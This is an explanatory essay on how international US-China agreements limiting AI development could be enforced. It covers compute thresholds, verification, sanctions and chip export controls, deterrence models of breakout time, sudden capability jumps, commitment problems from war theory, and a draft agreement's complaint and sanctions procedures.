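# Enforcing international AI agreements: sanctions and the problem of a sudden capability jump

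## What enforcing an AI agreement involves

In an international AI agreement, governments accept limits on how they and the companies in their territory develop artificial intelligence. Most proposals come from researchers who fear that AI systems will become able to cause catastrophes, either through misuse or because their developers lose control of them. The gravest worry is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. A country has little reason to limit its AI development while its rivals continue theirs, so the proposals usually centre on the United States and China, the two leading developers of advanced AI.

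Enforcement is what the other parties to an agreement do to prevent, stop or punish a violation. As of December 2026, no AI agreement between the United States and China has an enforcement mechanism, and the 2026 talks between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did not create one. Much of the evidence on whether enforcement could work therefore comes from arms control, export controls and modelling. Writers take four broad positions: that sanctions can keep the parties compliant, that the agreement itself needs to include enforcement mechanisms, that states should threaten to sabotage a violator's AI projects, or that rivals cannot enforce such an agreement.

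### What an agreement would restrict

Most proposals start from compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training, the stage in which a developer builds up a model's abilities, takes far more chips than running the finished model. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement could set its limit in either unit.

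A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement forbids or monitors an activity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and to monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed limit. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI hardware, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about a month. The proposal lets anyone keep at most sixteen H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100) together outside a monitored facility, and sixteen H100s would need about five years for the same run.

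Governments care about what a finished AI system can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. The proxy becomes less accurate over time because of algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A system that takes ten times the permitted compute today would fit under the limit in about two years at the slow end of that range, or seven months at the fast end.

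For this reason the proposals also restrict research. Barnett would limit work that raises general AI capabilities and work on distributed training, which spreads one training run across many separate clusters of chips. Under the proposals, governments would also track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, and would refuse to export chips, or the machines that make them, to places where nobody can monitor their use.

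### Rules, verification and enforcement

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping to these limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a verification mechanism as a way to give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking what a state declares and finding what it leaves out. Inspectors might discover that a declared data centre, reported as doing harmless work, is training a forbidden model. Finding a data centre that nobody reported takes other means, such as intelligence services and whistleblowers.

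Enforcement starts once someone has determined whether a party is complying with the agreement. Verification and enforcement can overlap in hardware, since a device that reports a chip's activity to inspectors might also be able to stop the chip. Baker and colleagues want stopping a chip to require approval from several parties, to guard against abuse.

The literature on AI agreements covers verification in far more depth than enforcement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats enforcement as outside its scope and leaves it to future research. It does suggest that responses should be proportionate, with a milder response to small-scale chip smuggling than to an unauthorised training run.

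### Iklé's question

Arms controllers noticed the same imbalance more than sixty years ago. In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and the debate focused on whether secret tests could be detected. Iklé thought this neglected the harder part of the problem, which was how to respond to a violation once it was detected. He had already argued in a 1960 memorandum for the research organisation RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh what it gains by cheating.

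A little notation, which is not Iklé's own, makes the point plain. Let G be what a state gains by cheating, p the probability that others detect it, q the probability that they respond once they have, and L the loss that their response inflicts. Cheating pays whenever

G > p × q × L.

Better inspection raises p, but p cannot exceed 1. If q is 0.1 and L is five times G, the expected loss is at most half the gain, so the state can expect a net gain from cheating even under perfect inspection.

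*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews Iklé's mostly gloomy answers about how states could respond to a detected violation. Iklé thought world opinion would count for little because public memory is short. He expected economic and political sanctions to have more effect on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and doubted that they would work without military measures behind them. The injured state can also take "restorative" measures, which return it to the military position it would have held without the agreement. If a violator fears nothing worse than that, its position is what Iklé called "heads you lose, tails we're even", because it comes out ahead if nobody reacts and roughly level if somebody does.

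Serious deterrence therefore needs punishment that goes beyond restoration, and imposing it also burdens the injured country. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice", since the public must carry a heavier defence burden and risk a faster arms race. A democracy might prefer to let the matter drop. Its leaders need evidence that voters will accept as authoritative and impartial. They must then ask those voters to spend money and accept risk over a violation that has already happened, even though doing so may undermine other policies toward the same rival that look more promising.

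With AI, even restoration is doubtful. An injured state can resume its own training, but it may have fallen behind, and it cannot confirm that the violator has destroyed an illegal model. Barnett points out that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and that nobody yet knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

The historical record gives Iklé a good deal of support. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied German rearmament under the Versailles Treaty, a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991 and North Korea's nuclear programme. In three of the four cases, the violator generally cared far more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. By 1927, eight years after Versailles, Britain and France had tired of enforcing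 the treaty.

Krasnoyarsk is the only one of the four cases that ended peacefully in compliance. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a radar there in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a bilateral limit on missile defences. Two American administrations insisted that Moscow tear it down, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence, though they allow that an earlier Soviet government might have held out longer. The United States could safely wait six years to resolve a dispute over an unfinished radar, but it is much less clear that anyone could safely wait that long over an AI project.

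These cases are a biased sample, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, because all of them involve violations. They can't show how often fear of a response deterred a state from cheating. Barnett is also somewhat more hopeful about AI agreements. He accepts that leaders might be reluctant to enforce one, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to act against violations. That seems plausible when an agreement is signed, but Versailles is a reason to doubt that it would still be true a decade later.

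### Why states have to enforce for themselves

Inside a country, a court can rule against a lawbreaker and the police can enforce the ruling. No equivalent exists for a great power. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto either measure.

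*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) observes that the inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, can only report a violation to the Security Council. The Council may then deadlock, as it did over Syria's use of chemical weapons. If the United States and China led an AI agreement, either could veto Council action against itself.

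What remains is self-help, the term in international relations for states that protect their interests by their own means. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that without special hardware only minor material pressures would hold the great powers to an AI agreement, and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. States that want more than that can choose among several kinds of response:

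- Loss of benefits: the other parties withdraw what membership brought, such as security guarantees or access to shared AI infrastructure.
- Sanctions: governments restrict trade, finance, technology or travel to change a state's conduct, and may add secondary sanctions, which penalise third parties that keep dealing with the target.
- Technology denial: supplier countries withhold AI chips and the equipment for making them.
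- Built-in shut-off: the parties hold keys to one another's AI hardware, and any of them can halt it by withholding its key.
- Sabotage: a state damages a rival's AI project, for example by a cyberattack, without going to open war.
- Force: a state attacks data centres or chip factories with its armed forces.

Sanctions and the loss of benefits leave a violator able to continue, so they succeed only if its government decides to stop. A shut-off, sabotage or an attack can interrupt the prohibited work directly. Technology denial falls between the two, because it limits how many chips a state can add but not its use of the chips it already has.

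### Four ways an agreement can fail

Which of these responses are useful depends on how the agreement breaks down. The simplest case is an overt violation. When Hitler disavowed the military clauses of Versailles in 1935, the Allies only objected verbally, according to Koch and colleagues. The AI equivalent would be a government that expels inspectors or announces a training run above the threshold. Other states wouldn't need to detect the violation, so only Iklé's question of how to respond would remain.

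The parties to an agreement must detect a covert violation before they can respond to it. The German governments of the 1920s evaded Versailles largely in secret, and conceded as little as they could when the Allies caught them. In AI, the worry is that a party will hide a development project from the others. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such projects become harder to find as the compute needed for a dangerous system falls, because a small facility looks much like any other building. Detection by one government may not be enough if others doubt its evidence. Roberts reported in 2001 that many American allies had come to distrust Washington's evidence of cheating, though he added that some may have found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishment.

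States can also leave an agreement legally. Several arms control treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left the ABM Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, though many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal. A state does not violate an agreement by withdrawing legally, which weakens the case for punishing it and makes the notice period the other parties' main protection. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, so that a party could leave in time to respond to an outsider building its own advanced data centre. The remaining parties would have only those four months to prepare for the departure.

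The last case is a capability jump by a country that has neither breached the agreement nor left it. A capability jump is an unexpected, rapid rise in what one country's AI systems can do, whether or not it broke a rule. Finke accepts that a cap on training compute would not halt AI progress, since better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained under the cap. A laboratory might therefore find a way to produce a dangerous system with a permitted amount of compute. Restrictions on research would make some such discoveries violations, but others could come from permitted work or predate the agreement. The other parties would then have to penalise a state for something they had agreed to allow, or lower the cap. If that state were the United States or China, lowering the cap would in practice need the consent of the country that had just pulled ahead.

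## How a sudden capability jump defeats enforcement

An AI agreement adds a deadline to Iklé's problem, because a penalty may no longer matter to a state that has already secured its advantage. The earlier inequality can take this into account if q now stands for the whole chance that a penalty arrives in time. With B for the gain from breaking away and C for the cost of the penalty, the state complies while

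B < q × C.

The penalty arrives in time only if other states detect the breakaway, agree to act, and make their action hurt before the advantage is secure. So q is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each assuming the earlier ones succeeded. A capability jump can change every term in the inequality. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Before the jump | After the jump |
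|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking away (B) | 10 | 30 |
| Cost of the penalty (C) | 40 | 25 |
| Chance that others detect the breakaway | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that they then act | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance that the penalty bites in time | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance that a penalty arrives in time (q) | 0.504 | 0.168 |
| Expected penalty (q × C) | about 20 | about 4 |
| Result | the state complies | the state breaks away |

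With q at 0.168, deterrence would need a penalty of about 179, seven times the 25 available. Better inspection could not deter the state, because the gain of 30 now exceeds the penalty, and the state would break away even if it were certain to be penalized.

Of the three changes, either a larger gain or worse timing would be enough on its own to make the state stop complying. A less severe penalty alone would not, because the expected penalty would still be 12.6, against a gain of 10.

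The inequality assumes a government that weighs gains against losses and has no other reason to comply with the agreement. A government that feared superintelligence might see no gain in breaking it, in which case it would not need to be deterred.

### A larger gain and a weaker penalty

B is only the extra benefit a state would get by leaving rather than staying. It may be very small for a government that believes superintelligence is decades away, but a sudden capability jump can persuade the same government that it is close to building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, expects that a state in this position may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks it can get there before anyone stops it.

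The prize can have this effect even if it isn't real. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller discusses what enthusiasts expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of important tasks better than people. They hope for weapons that no rival can resist, defences against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. Mueller argues that leaders will act on their beliefs about the technology, whether or not they are correct. An overrated laboratory result could therefore raise B for as long as leaders believe in it.

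The penalty weakens when the state depends less on the countries that would impose it. Much of what a coalition can withhold is AI hardware. MIRI describes a very narrow supply chain, in which Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only source of the most advanced lithography machines. If a country is cut off from that chain, its chips eventually wear out and become obsolete. But if a jump comes from better methods, the country can do more with the chips it already owns and wait longer before the shortage hurts. The rewards for staying in the agreement lose value too. MIRI would offer members access to the coalition's computing clusters, which would not tempt a country whose own systems had become better than anything running on them.

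More broadly, Finke notes that a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with countries that lack it, and that nobody knows whether they will. Still, C probably falls more slowly than B rises. A country that relies on imported oil and machinery would still need them right after a breakthrough, and it would take years to build an economy that didn't.

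### Breakout time against response time

Breakout time is how long a state needs, after it starts to break away from an agreement, to gain an advantage that others can no longer undo. Response time is how long the others need to detect the move, agree on a response and make it damaging to that state. If response time is longer than breakout time, the chance that a penalty works in time falls towards zero, however large the penalty is.

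Arms controllers have long judged treaties by this comparison. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) concluded that no other standard had proved workable in almost forty years of arms control. It also linked the looser standards of the 1960s and 1970s to the belief that small changes in the balance between two very large arsenals made no military difference. On that view, the other side could tolerate a few hidden missiles and had time to react. It is unclear whether AI allows a similar margin.

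Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, quantifies the comparison by modelling two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development for 36 months. The follower is six months behind the leader and might secretly resume work. If the leader finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes. The time available, which Gan calls the response window, is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen position, minus any delay in restarting.

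In the model, each country values the pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and an unanswered breakout at 3.2. A country that cheats therefore risks losing 1.5 if caught in time, for the chance to gain 0.7 if not, and cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. That threshold is low, and it deters only a government that weighs the payoffs this way. A government that cheated anyway at that level of monitoring would succeed about two times in three.

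The only punishment in the model is a return to the race. Iklé thought that merely restoring the situation before an agreement was too weak a punishment to deter cheating. It works in this model because Gan assumes that both countries find an open race far worse than the pause, so a country that cheats and ends up back in the race is worse off than it was during the pause.

A shorter window requires more monitoring. If inspectors make findings at an average rate of m a month and the window lasts w months, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so halving the window means doubling the rate to keep the same chance. Monitoring costs money, and in Gan's example the two countries will not pay for enough of it once the window drops below 6.89 months.

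The window shrinks even when both countries comply. Both keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and can cover the same distance faster. The follower needs 12 months if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months after a year of compliance and 5.74 after two. An alarm ten months into a breakout would therefore come early enough if the breakout began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in. Cooperation can no longer be sustained from month 18.9, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. If the leader needs two months to restart, that point comes at month 10.9.

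Gan models a window that shrinks steadily, but the same equations can be used to estimate the effect of a sudden jump. At any given level of capability, the follower's research speed doubles every 12 months as compute accumulates. A discovery that doubled this speed on the first day would therefore immediately cut the window from 12 months to 8.61. A discovery that tripled it would have the same effect as about 19 months of compute growth, which is just past the last date at which cooperation can be supported.

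When rivals are closer, there is less time to begin with. A follower that had as much compute as the leader, and gained nothing from copying it, would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would buy at Gan's baseline price. The six-month case matters because Finke, citing recent estimates, puts the American lead over China at around seven months.

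The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and in the model a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. In the same calibration, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful, for example because a country could exploit it before its rival retook the lead.

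Faster detection would help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices attached to AI chips that report compliance almost in real time. A violator would then have to complete its decisive move extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. But governments would still take as long to agree on a response, and an embargo would still take as long to do damage. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft calls effective response probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, and a sudden capability jump leaves less time to respond.

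### When compute stops tracking capability

The worked example keeps the chance of detection at 0.8 after the jump, which may be too high. A discovery that sharply cuts the compute needed for a given capability can make small facilities dangerous while every declared figure stays within the limits.

Defenders of agreements rely on the opposite. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China would pause AI development in 2035 at roughly the level of top human experts and resume in 2040. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and would struggle to stay hidden.

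At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, better methods would erase a thirtyfold handicap in about ten months to three years. Those rates describe an open industry with thousands of researchers and plenty of chips for experiments, so a small team in hiding should be much slower. MIRI thinks that a rogue state short of compute would need many years of research to cancel out a coalition's advantage, which seems right for ordinary progress. But a sudden discovery could cancel it out much sooner, and the team that made the discovery wouldn't need many people or chips to exploit it.

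The same dependence on chips affects states that threaten each other's AI projects instead of signing an agreement. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that mutual threats are stable only while rivals can see and interfere with each other's projects. Both are probably easy now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

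### Enforcers who change their minds

In the example, the chance that other states act also stays the same, but a jump gives them reasons not to act. The country that has pulled ahead can offer access to its systems, and a government that wants them for its hospitals or its army will hesitate to join an embargo. Others may decide that their best protection is to catch up, which would leave a smaller coalition to deal with more violators. MIRI expects that states with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt that they can stop a breakaway project.

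Gan's model suggests that a small shift in expectations could be enough to end cooperation. In the main example, each country expects to win half of the control at stake if the agreement collapses into an open race, and the pause preserves the same division. If the leader's share rises to 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to break out. The last date at which cooperation can be sustained then moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60% it moves to month 2.9. A jump by the leader could therefore drive the follower out of an agreement that the leader was still keeping.

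An injured state may also find its own response too dangerous. Gan tries a version in which an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the figure the underlying scenario implies. The leader would then rather stay paused and let its rival advance than restart the race, so its threat to restart is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter the rival. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. A government might therefore let a violation pass because it accepts the treaty's premise about how dangerous the technology is, and not because a response is expensive and unpopular, as it was for Iklé's democracies.

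### A jump that breaks no rule

The analysis so far has assumed that others can punish a state only after it breaks away from the agreement. The hardest case to enforce against is a country that jumps ahead in capability while following the rules, because the penalty C applies only to violations.

Other states could still put pressure on a country whose capabilities jump without breaking the rules, but they would not be enforcing the agreement. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks threats are more credible when governments set out a range of responses in advance, each with a clear trigger. He distinguishes coercion that upholds defined safety standards from a pre-emptive strike, which arises partly because no such standards exist. A jump within the rules would not trigger any of the agreed responses. If other states imposed sanctions anyway,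 the country responsible, and probably many neutral governments, would see them as punishment for success.

One option is to change the rules quickly. MIRI's draft agreement lets a technical body lower the compute thresholds immediately when delay would be a security risk, and the change stands for 30 days unless the agreement's council objects. Further training of the kind that produced the jump would then be a violation. But the existing system would remain, and the country that owns it could refuse to comply.

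The remaining remedy is exit. Finke considers whether international law would allow it even if the agreement had no withdrawal clause. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
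- The change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

Finke thinks the most likely trigger would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. A sudden jump by a member could undermine the basis of the agreement just as badly. The condition that the change was unforeseen looks harder to meet, since governments that limited AI for fear of a sudden advance could hardly claim they had not foreseen one.

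A withdrawal clause avoids the argument, but members must still wait out the notice period. Finke's four-month period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so it suits a threat from an outsider who still has to build one. If a member has already made a capability jump, the others have no breach to cite and must stay bound for four months while the leader keeps using its new capability. In Gan's example, a four-month delay before any response would require the window to start at 10.9 months or more, and it falls below that within the first half-year of the pause.

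Leaving the agreement also gives the other countries very little. They regain the freedom to race against a country that is already ahead of them, but lose whatever limits the agreement still placed on that country.

### The commitment problem

A country that had jumped ahead might want to keep the agreement alive, and could promise not to exploit its lead. But it could break that promise later, when the others were too weak to stop it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

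*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of why rational governments fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they still fight, Fearon argues, is that they cannot always trust each other to uphold the settlement, even when they understand each other's motives perfectly.

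Suppose one state is about to become much stronger. To avoid a war while it is still weak, it offers its rival generous terms. Once it is strong, though, it will demand better terms for itself, and no court or police force can hold it to the old ones. The rival can foresee this, so it compares its chances in a fight today with the best deal it can get now, followed by worse deals from then on. If the coming decline is steep enough, it fights. In Fearon's phrase, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept", and it may attack even if it never expects to be attacked.

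Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism lies behind several apparently different causes of war. Bargains fail when power shifts between one period and the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the stakes after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. For patient states there is a simple version. Let Δ be the rise in the stronger state's chance of winning a war, and d the fraction of the stakes that a war would destroy. The declining state prefers to fight now if

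Δ × (1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the critical shift is 25 percentage points. A rival with a 50% chance of winning can still be bought off if that chance is about to rise to 70%, but not if it is about to rise to 80%. If war would destroy half the stakes or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points.

A nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy far more than half of what either cares about, so by this reasoning even a huge jump in AI capability should not make all-out war attractive. A cyberattack on a data centre would do much less damage, which makes it easier to justify as preventive action. But the formula fits sabotage only loosely, because war in the model settles the dispute for good, while sabotage may only delay a rival.

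Germany before the First World War is Fearon's main example. Its leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, which would let Russia press harder in the Balkans and threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia might gladly have promised restraint in exchange for safety from attack, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was strong. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growing power caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk it.

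*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. The theory applies just as directly to sanctions. Fearon notes that preventive war would be unnecessary if the declining state could commit to fighting later, after the shift, because its rival's demands would then stay modest. Members of an agreement that relies on sanctions must make a similar commitment to punish a country after the jump, when doing so would hurt them more and be less likely to work. If they doubt they would follow through, they have a reason to act before the jump is complete.

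### When a bargain survives

All of this depends on a large, fast shift in power. Powell reviews a model in which two states bargain over territory that is a source of strength, so each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. If power shifts smoothly with each concession, the two never fight, because the weaker side gives ground gradually and never loses enough at once to make war worthwhile. Fighting becomes certain only when a single concession brings a large enough jump in strength. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, that jump must again be at least 0.25.

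By analogy, an AI agreement could survive steady progress if its members kept adjusting the terms. To do that, they would need to see the progress, which may be hard. In Gan's example of paused rivals, the time needed to close the gap between their AI systems halves while the gap itself stays the same.

Another option is for the rising state to give away or limit some of its new strength, which can be worthwhile if it removes the motive for an attack. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of compensation, under which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain something as well. A country that made an AI breakthrough could hand over the method or put the system under joint control. But handing over the method would spread a capability that the agreement was supposed to contain. It would also make the leader and follower near equals, who in Gan's model have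 the least time to respond to cheating.

The most sceptical reply is that a jump would confer less power than people fear. Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues thirty years after his paper on war, argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would need thousands of components to work together the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. The defender could also add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. A country that could still destroy its rival's cities could resist coercion over anything it cared about enough. Countries also have to manufacture inventions and bring them into military use before the balance of power changes, which gives others time to adapt.

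If Fearon is right, the shift in power between nuclear states is small and the bargain holds. His argument is strongest on invasion and coercion. It doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that might become threats in their own right. Governments that signed an agreement because they feared losing control of AI would still face that danger, even if the country that jumped ahead gained no leverage over anyone.

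Leaders also have to believe the reassuring analysis. Mueller points out that a government that expects its rival to become invincible has the same motive for a preventive attack whether or not it is right. He adds that China's leaders might not want to attack. They could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what research they could, and count on putting it to use faster.

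## The case for sanctions and coordinated pressure

The case for sanctions rests on the fact that no country today can build advanced AI entirely from its own resources. The United States depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories, and China still buys foreign chipmaking tools after years of trying to replace them. If the supplier countries acted together, they could make it very expensive for a state to break an AI agreement or stay outside one, and could do so before a capability jump made the penalty irrelevant. Governments can also start with mild sanctions and lift them once the target complies, so they may be more willing to impose them than to attack a data centre.

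How well sanctions work depends a lot on the target. If the United States and China both support an agreement and a third country breaks it, they have nearly all the leverage. If one of them breaks it, the coalition loses a founder and faces an opponent that can retaliate.

### The coalition and its terms

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 describes such a coalition in some detail. The United States and China are the only initial members of its Executive Council, and other countries join as ordinary parties. A technical body runs inspections and keeps the chip registers, though either Council member can veto its decisions. Monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP and training is banned above 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site for any training run between those thresholds, and both must approve it in writing. The draft sets a separate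 limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement, because developers have already released many powerful ones for anyone to download.

One of the definitions would make enforcement easier by requiring the parties to assume that any unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser would therefore have to show that a forbidden run took place, but not what the developer meant to do with the result.

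Economic pressure applies first to countries that never sign. Under Article VI, the parties normally approve chip sales to one another and normally refuse them to everyone else. They also need authorisation to sell outsiders other advanced chips, including many not designed for AI. The rules on chipmaking machines are stricter, because even a sale to a fellow party needs the consent of both Council members, who must consider whether the buyer might later withdraw. Scher and colleagues justify the difference by noting that a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for many. The Council may also cap total chip production so that no party can build up a stockpile and then leave. Most governments would have to choose between AI hardware under supervision and hardly any at all.

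A party must give twelve months' notice before withdrawing, three times what Finke recommends. It must also hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before it leaves. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would probably leave without giving up its hardware. That would breach the agreement and give the other parties legal grounds to punish it, which they would not have after an ordinary withdrawal.

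### From complaint to sanctions

Under Article XI, a party that suspects another of cheating notifies that state, the Council and the head of the technical body. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, allows ten days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Council for an inspection. Once the Council orders one, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council then finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

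Protective actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Article XII says that parties should normally try other measures first:

- trade restrictions or economic sanctions
- restrictions on assets
- visa bans
- an appeal to the UN Security Council

The parties may skip these steps in an emergency. They also promise not to retaliate against a measured protective action. That promise does not cover sanctions, so a state that loses its chip supply could retaliate with an embargo without breaking the agreement. Extending the promise to sanctions would be an easy improvement, although a government already violating the agreement might ignore it.

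Voting is a bigger problem. The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres, and presumably a finding against itself. A Council of two could act very quickly against any other country, but the two founders would have to rely on unilateral measures against each other. Article XII allows a party to act without the Council's prior approval, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

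The draft also doesn't specify which goods the parties would withhold as sanctions, for how long, or how they would compensate members whose companies lost sales. A government tempted to cheat could therefore only guess how severe the sanctions would be.

### Why AI hardware is easy to withhold

Advanced AI chips would be harder to replace under sanctions than oil, which an embargoed country can usually buy from another seller, perhaps at a worse price. Almost all of these chips come from TSMC, which relies on ASML's machines. Scher and colleagues think that probably only two or three of TSMC's plants support the manufacturing process used for most of them. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle.

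These firms are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and Japan is another important supplier of tools. Five or six governments could therefore impose an effective embargo, whereas most other industries would require dozens. The United States can also control some exports from other countries, because its foreign direct product rules require licences for certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. It uses these rules to restrict exports of chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

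The largest estimate of this leverage concerns chipmaking tools. In ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, Saif Khan, a former American official who worked on the export controls, discusses his think tank's projection. It finds that ending exports of these tools now could leave China producing about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. DUV, or deep ultraviolet lithography, is an older way of printing patterns on chips than the one ASML's most advanced machines use. The gap would be far too large for smugglers to close. But the projection comes from people who favour such controls, and the effect would take roughly a decade to build up.

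Observers disagree about whether American leverage over China is growing or shrinking. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that China's best AI chips are falling further behind American ones, largely because of export controls. But the Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market this year, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%. Beijing has also banned imports of some Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *China bans import of some Nvidia chips*, so threatening to withhold those chips would make little sense.

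Both trends can be real. Chinese firms could dominate a home market that remains short of good chips, and their factories would still need foreign tools and parts. The leverage of sanctions would then come less from finished chips and more from chipmaking equipment, where it is probably stronger but slower to take effect.

### What denial can and cannot stop

The quickest measure is to cut off rented computing, which lets a company train a model on chips in another country without importing them. The data centre's owner can end that access immediately. China relies on rented computing a good deal. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips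 another 7%. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing. Scher and colleagues would let non-parties rent monitored chips, but note that the coalition could ban this too.

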